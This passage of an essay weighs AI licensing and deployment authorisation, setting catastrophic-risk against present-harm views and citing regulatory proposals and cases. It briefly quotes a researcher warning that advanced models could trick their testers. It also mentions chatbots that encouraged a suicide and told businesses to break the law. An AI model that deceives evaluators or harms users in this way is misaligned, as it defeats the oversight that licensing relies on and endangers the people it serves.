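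A regulator can reduce the problem by publishing how much doubt remains and making approval temporary. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a lighter reassessment about every three months. An official who sees only the word "passed" will probably approve a model, even if it still has an 8% chance of being dangerous. Knowing that figure would allow the official to refuse it. If political pressure leads officials to hide the doubt, the critics are right, and the certificate could make a catastrophe more likely.

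*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. California's frontier AI law responds by requiring companies to disclose evidence of how they handle risk and empowering public bodies to verify it. A catastrophic-risk ethicist would welcome the disclosure, but the law doesn't require a developer to hold back a model while officials check the evidence.

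### If rivals don't wait

Refusing to authorise a model does less good if another developer soon releases a similar one. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if released now and a 1% chance after another year of safety work. During that year, a careless foreign rival might release its own model, with a 5% risk, but it would give up if the first model were already out. If the rival has a 10% chance of releasing first, waiting brings the total risk to about 1.5%, so the delay helps. At a 30% chance, the total is about 2.5%, and the delay makes things worse. The two options are equally risky when the rival's chance of releasing first is about 20%.

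This objection is serious, but it largely depends on assuming that an early release at home would stop the rival. If the rival would go ahead anyway, its risk exists either way, and the year of safety work still helps. Rules about training can also slow rivals, because good security stops them from stealing a finished model.

Shared limits would help more. Pachocki has proposed that frontier developers commit to stop at a certain level of capability until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better).

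Davidmanheim objects that companies divide words into different numbers of pieces, called tokens. If two models predict the same passage equally well overall, but one company divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the second model has two-thirds as much error per token and looks more advanced than it is. Measuring error per character would fix this, but each company would still need a way to check the others. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

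### Who controls the gate

Longtermists who fear a permanent dictatorship have their own reason to distrust a powerful licensing office, because a government that can deny the public a model might still keep it for its soldiers and police. Licensing may also strengthen the largest companies, as Anderljung and colleagues warned.

Catastrophic-risk ethicists should weigh the risk of lasting tyranny alongside the risk of extinction. If licensing cuts the chance of losing control of AI by one percentage point but raises the chance of an equally bad tyranny by two, they should oppose it. Published standards, appeals to a court and decisions shared between several bodies would make licensing harder to abuse.

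Regulating only release leaves companies as the sole users of any model the public can't have. Mills describes one idea under discussion, in which the strongest models would stay inside the top companies and outsiders would get access through specialised products. Unless companies needed a licence for internal use, a few executives would decide what those models do. That is also a concentration of power, and voters can't remove those executives.

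### Approval, a ban or more speed

People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about authorisation. Its supporters think developers could eventually produce good enough evidence to justify approving a system, while supporters of a ban doubt that anyone can do this for a system smarter than its testers. One researcher told Mills that such models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If that is right, testing them removes very little risk, and a licensing office will eventually approve a system that causes a disaster.

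In practice, a ban and strict licensing can be close. The Future of Life Institute calls for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it. A strict licensing law could have the same effect for years. An important difference is that a legislature would normally have to repeal a ban written into law, whereas a regulator can grant a licence without another vote.

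Others take the danger seriously but fear delay more. They may hope that a safe superintelligence will prevent pandemics or nuclear war, or think that a careless rival is only months behind. They could still accept a short review of a finished model, since testers can learn the most then, but would oppose holding up training for years. They would give the regulator a deadline, while supporters of strict approval would make the developer wait until its safety case was convincing.

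## How present-harm ethicists would judge authorisation

A present-harm ethicist would probably start with the benefits program, which a catastrophic-risk ethicist could leave for later. A family can't refuse to let the tax authority score its application, and it can't switch to another tax authority. Most theories of rights and justice hold that whoever imposes a system on people who can't avoid it owes them a justification before it can hurt them. The present-harm ethicist would therefore support authorisation, and would extend it to software that nobody expects to cause a catastrophe. Her main objection to current proposals would be that they require authorisation for models, when most of the harm depends on how people use them.

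### Unlawful until justified

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, turn this view into a legal proposal. A high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, policing or public benefits, would be unlawful until its provider showed that it met five requirements. Read alongside the European data protection principles they rely on, the requirements are roughly these:

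- **Security.** The system doesn't endanger people's safety or expose their data.
- **Non-discrimination.** It doesn't treat people worse because of characteristics such as ethnicity or sex.
- **Accuracy.** The data are correct, and the method suits the task.
- **Appropriateness.** The purpose is legitimate, and the provider uses only the data it needs. An employer choosing the best candidate doesn't need to know who might take maternity leave.
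- **Correctability.** People can contest a decision and get mistakes put right.

Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish justifying a decision from explaining it. A bank might explain clearly that it refused a woman a loan because she was married, but it couldn't justify the refusal, because American law forbids lenders to use marital status.

The same technique could be licensed for one purpose but not another. Researchers found that people who searched for Parkinson's disease on Bing tended to have slight tremors in their mouse movements that only machine learning could detect. A health service could get a licence to use this for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to avoid people likely to fall ill could not. Malgieri and Pasquale would also consider licensing face recognition to find terrorists, but not to catch benefit cheats.

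The provider would have to publish its justification, or a summary, so that people could use it to challenge decisions. Audits and renewals would catch companies that broke their promises after getting a licence. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that the scheme may look unworkable now that so many companies use AI, and suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, such as running systems that affect more than a million people. Because such a threshold would miss a start-up that scores schoolchildren, Malgieri and Pasquale would give small firms lighter duties in some cases but no general exemption.

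They don't think lawsuits and fines are enough. Large companies can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, and *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) adds that AI's complexity makes it hard to trace what caused an injury and expensive to sue. Acting late can also cause harm. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika after many people had come to rely on them, and some users were badly distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the bans were right but that a check before launch would have avoided the dilemma. That may be too hopeful, since dependence on a chatbot might appear only after months of use.

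### What drug approval gets right and wrong

The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns for AI regulation, asked former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists whether AI needs its own version of the FDA, the American drug regulator. Many said it does not, at least not in the same form. But the institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) recommends copying several of the FDA's methods.

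The drug regulator's control over entry to the market matters most, because it gives a company a strong reason to cooperate. The company must also pay for the evidence, and over the decades people have learned a great deal from this evidence about how drugs work. By contrast, when AI companies attack their own models to look for weaknesses, they choose the tests and usually keep the process private.

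The FDA also asks whether a drug works, while AI policy has mostly asked whether a system is safe and taken its benefits for granted. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor show the danger of this with an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly relying on what doctors already knew. A regulator that demanded proof that the tool helped patients in hospitals would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

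The AI Now Institute is much less impressed by the FDA's oversight after approval, when its powers weaken. It also worries about the agency's independence. By one estimate, company fees paid for 65% of the FDA's work in 2022, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to spend the money. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. An AI regulator would have an additional conflict of interest if it had to rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to test those companies' products.

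Malgieri and Pasquale are more favourable to fees, because a regulator needs funding. The FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission, which did most of the American enforcement against AI companies, had $430 million in 2023. Fees seem acceptable if legislators set them and the companies have no say in how the regulator spends them.

### One model, many uses

The AI Now Institute thinks drug-style approval works best for particular applications, because general-purpose models have undefined uses, a problem Gebru and Torres described. Carpenter (2024) has similar doubts about approving frontier models, because the product is hard to define and its harms are deeply uncertain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more optimistic, and draws lessons from the FDA for general-purpose models and the companies that build on them.

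A model's test score is a poor guide to the harm it causes. In an invented example, two benefits offices each use the same model to check 100,000 claims for fraud. The model catches 95% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 950 | 19,000 |
| Honest claims flagged | 4,950 | 4,000 |
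| Share of flagged claims that are honest | 84% | 17% |

In the first office, most of the people under suspicion are innocent. Testing the model alone couldn't have revealed this, because it depends on who applies. The harm also depends on what the staff do next. A false alarm takes ten minutes to clear up if a caseworker rings the claimant about a missing form, but the family may lose its home if the office stops the payments first, as the Dutch tax authority did.

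A regulator that approves uses would instead ask whether an AI system may operate in a particular place, for a particular purpose and under particular conditions, which is the question in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026). The AI Now Institute distinguishes the "users" of such a system, who are the officials who buy it, from its "subjects", who are the people they use it on. A system can work very well for its users and still do ruinous harm to some of its subjects.

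A present-harm ethicist would therefore want the people subject to an AI system to have a say in its approval. The AI Now Institute suggests advisory committees that include the communities most at risk, and notes that the FDA meets with industry far more often than with the public. Dutch parents could have told a committee that small paperwork mistakes were leading to enormous bills, which an engineer testing the model would probably not have known.

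She would also want the office to keep checking error rates, since both the software and the claimants change, and to give people a real way to appeal. The EU's highest court warned in 2022 that when nobody can tell why a program selected someone, that person may lose the right to an effective remedy. Finally, the regulator needs the power to withdraw a system. Benefits software is easier to withdraw than a model people have downloaded, provided the office still employs enough caseworkers to work without it.

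Chatbots and image generators need different treatment because the public uses them directly. Malgieri and Pasquale criticise the draft EU law for letting chatbots launch without a prior assessment, and point to a suicide that a chatbot had encouraged. A regulator could test these products in their finished form, with their safeguards in place. Before X released Grok's image editor, for example, testers could have checked whether it would undress a woman in an ordinary photograph.

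Approval by use could mean a lot of paperwork. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules about use can be as onerous as rules about models, and often more so. If 500 councils buy the same fraud program, they could need 500 approvals instead of one. A regulator could save work by examining the program's common features once and asking each council only about its own claimants, data and appeals. The councils would still need these local checks, since the two offices above differed only in their claimants.

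### A secret test of hacking ability

The voluntary review under President Trump's executive order includes a classified cyber benchmark and addresses only security, one of Malgieri and Pasquale's five requirements. A model could complete the review without anyone checking whether it ranks women below equally qualified men.

A present-harm ethicist still has good reason to want such tests, because a patient whose hospital can't function after a cyberattack is an identifiable victim too. Some secrecy is also reasonable, since publishing a hacking test might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But that doesn't justify hiding a hiring program's error rate, or keeping the review's rules from the people the review is supposed to protect.

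She would worry that a benefits office might treat a completed cyber review as government approval for any purpose. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* makes a similar point about the licence that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in 2023 for AI above a certain level of capability. It argues that licensing alone is not enough to oversee language models, especially if it covers only the most capable ones.

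### Would licensing help the largest companies?

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of the case for extinction risk and oppose licensing the development of models. Their 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that criminals would ignore the rule and that falling costs would make it harder to enforce. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image-recognition program to a given standard became 44 times cheaper. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2.3 million in seven years. They conclude that licensing could provide a few years' delay at most, unless governments watched everyone's computing very closely.

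They also argue that licences would leave the market to a few large companies, which is bad for job applicants. Suppose a good candidate applies to ten employers, each using software that wrongly rejects one good candidate in five. If the programs err independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same program and it treats her the same way each time, the chance is one in five. Approval by use could have the same effect if only one supplier could afford the process.

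Narayanan and Kapoor regard the industry's lobbying for licences as regulatory capture. Established companies could more easily afford the cost and might then dismiss their critics as outsiders who don't understand AI.

*AI as Normal Technology* also argues on moral grounds that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and it counts estimates of AI catastrophe among those beliefs. It would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand harm from any source. A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, suggests screening synthetic biology orders and helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws.

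That essay describes an extraordinary intervention as one that acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses the normal democratic process. A licence for benefits software, passed by a legislature after the Dutch scandal, would do none of these things. Narayanan and Kapoor say that society must regulate highly consequential uses of AI, but they warn that whole fields make poor categories. Reading a scanned form and deciding a claim both count as benefits work, for example, but carry very different risks. A sensible scheme would therefore license particular tasks rather than whole fields.

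Supporters of licensing frontier models can reply that the licences Anderljung and colleagues had in mind were only for the riskiest activities, so most small companies would never need one. They can also point out that not all supporters run AI companies. *Certified Safe* lists Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The objections that licensing is easy to evade and that it would crush competition are also in some tension, although both could be true if honest small firms gave up while criminals carried on.

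The claim that large companies want licences may also be out of date. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, told the *Guardian* in April 2026 that a recent OpenAI paper sounded like a request for more oversight, but that AI companies had lobbied successfully for an administration hostile to regulation. If she is right, the companies may prefer no licence, or a weak one they helped write.

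The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the later essay replies, thinks AI justifies extraordinary rules because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers. Events since then partly support both sides. AI models have broken into the British government's hardest test network, which strengthens the case for a short review that gives defenders time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept such a review, since they regard voluntary tests before release as a fairly mild measure. But good basic security would have stopped nearly all of the real AI-assisted attacks that Britain reported in November, which fits their argument for resilience.

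### Two proposals in Congress

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that these developers would also face outside audits twice a year. Breaking the safety rules could cost them up to $1 million a day. For three years, the draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models.

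According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the proposed freeze would still let states regulate how people use AI, so a state law on hiring software would survive. But it would override a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The AI Now Institute calls such documentation the minimum an evaluator needs to judge the products built on a model. The freeze would therefore make it harder to approve AI products for particular uses, even though states could still regulate those uses.

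States don't always use the powers they keep. In May, Tech Times reported that Colorado had replaced its law against AI discrimination, before it took effect, with a framework that requires only notice.

Labour unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. So did the Alliance for Secure AI, although it praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that states had already done far more for child safety and consumer protection. A present-harm ethicist could accept the audits and reject the freeze, since the two were joined only as a political bargain. Inspecting a developer does not require stopping California from asking what is in the developer's training data.

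Democrats in Congress addressed the two concerns in separate proposals on the same Wednesday in October 2026. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. That day, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for "catastrophic" risks. Because the proposals are separate, legislators don't have to trade one protection for the other, but they can easily pass one and forget the other.

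Nobody could sue after an extinction, which is a good reason to treat the two kinds of harm differently. But money can't undo a child's suicide either, or the years a child spent in foster care because a tax authority bankrupted the parents. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that some wrongs are too serious to compensate afterwards, and they see licensing as an addition to lawsuits. A present-harm ethicist would probably welcome the liability draft but still ask for prior approval of the systems most likely to cause such losses.

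### People who need the benefit now

Prior approval can also keep useful systems from people who need them, including some of the worst off. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that welfare rules are so complicated that people already ask chatbots for help, while cautious governments offer little of their own. But New York City launched a chatbot without adequate testing, and it told businesses to break the law.

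Suppose a program searches a benefits office's records. Each month it would find 2,000 people who are entitled to money they haven't claimed, and it would wrongly stop payments to 50 others. A six-month review would delay help for 12,000 people and spare 300 from having their payments wrongly stopped. An official who compared only the number of people affected might skip the review, but one who cared about rights would object that the 300 shouldn't be harmed for everyone else's benefit.

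If the regulator approves each use separately, the office can start looking for unclaimed benefits at once, because nobody loses money that way, and wait for approval before it lets the program stop any payments. If the regulator could only approve or refuse the whole model, it would have to fail either the people with unclaimed benefits or the people whose payments might be wrongly stopped.

Some systems can't be divided like this. A diagnostic tool, for example, may save some patients and mislead the doctors of others. But a patient can agree to a risk for her own health, as people do in drug trials, whereas a claimant whose payments stop may be bearing a risk for the benefit of taxpayers. A regulator could allow a supervised trial of the diagnostic tool in a few hospitals while it waits for better evidence. It should also ask whether delay would have any benefit. Holding back the sepsis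 tool would have spared doctors many false alarms.

An understaffed regulator could delay good systems for years, so present-harm ethicists who want prior approval should also want the regulator to be well funded and have firm deadlines. If the regulator missed a deadline, the applicant could begin a small trial with human checks, but not a full launch.
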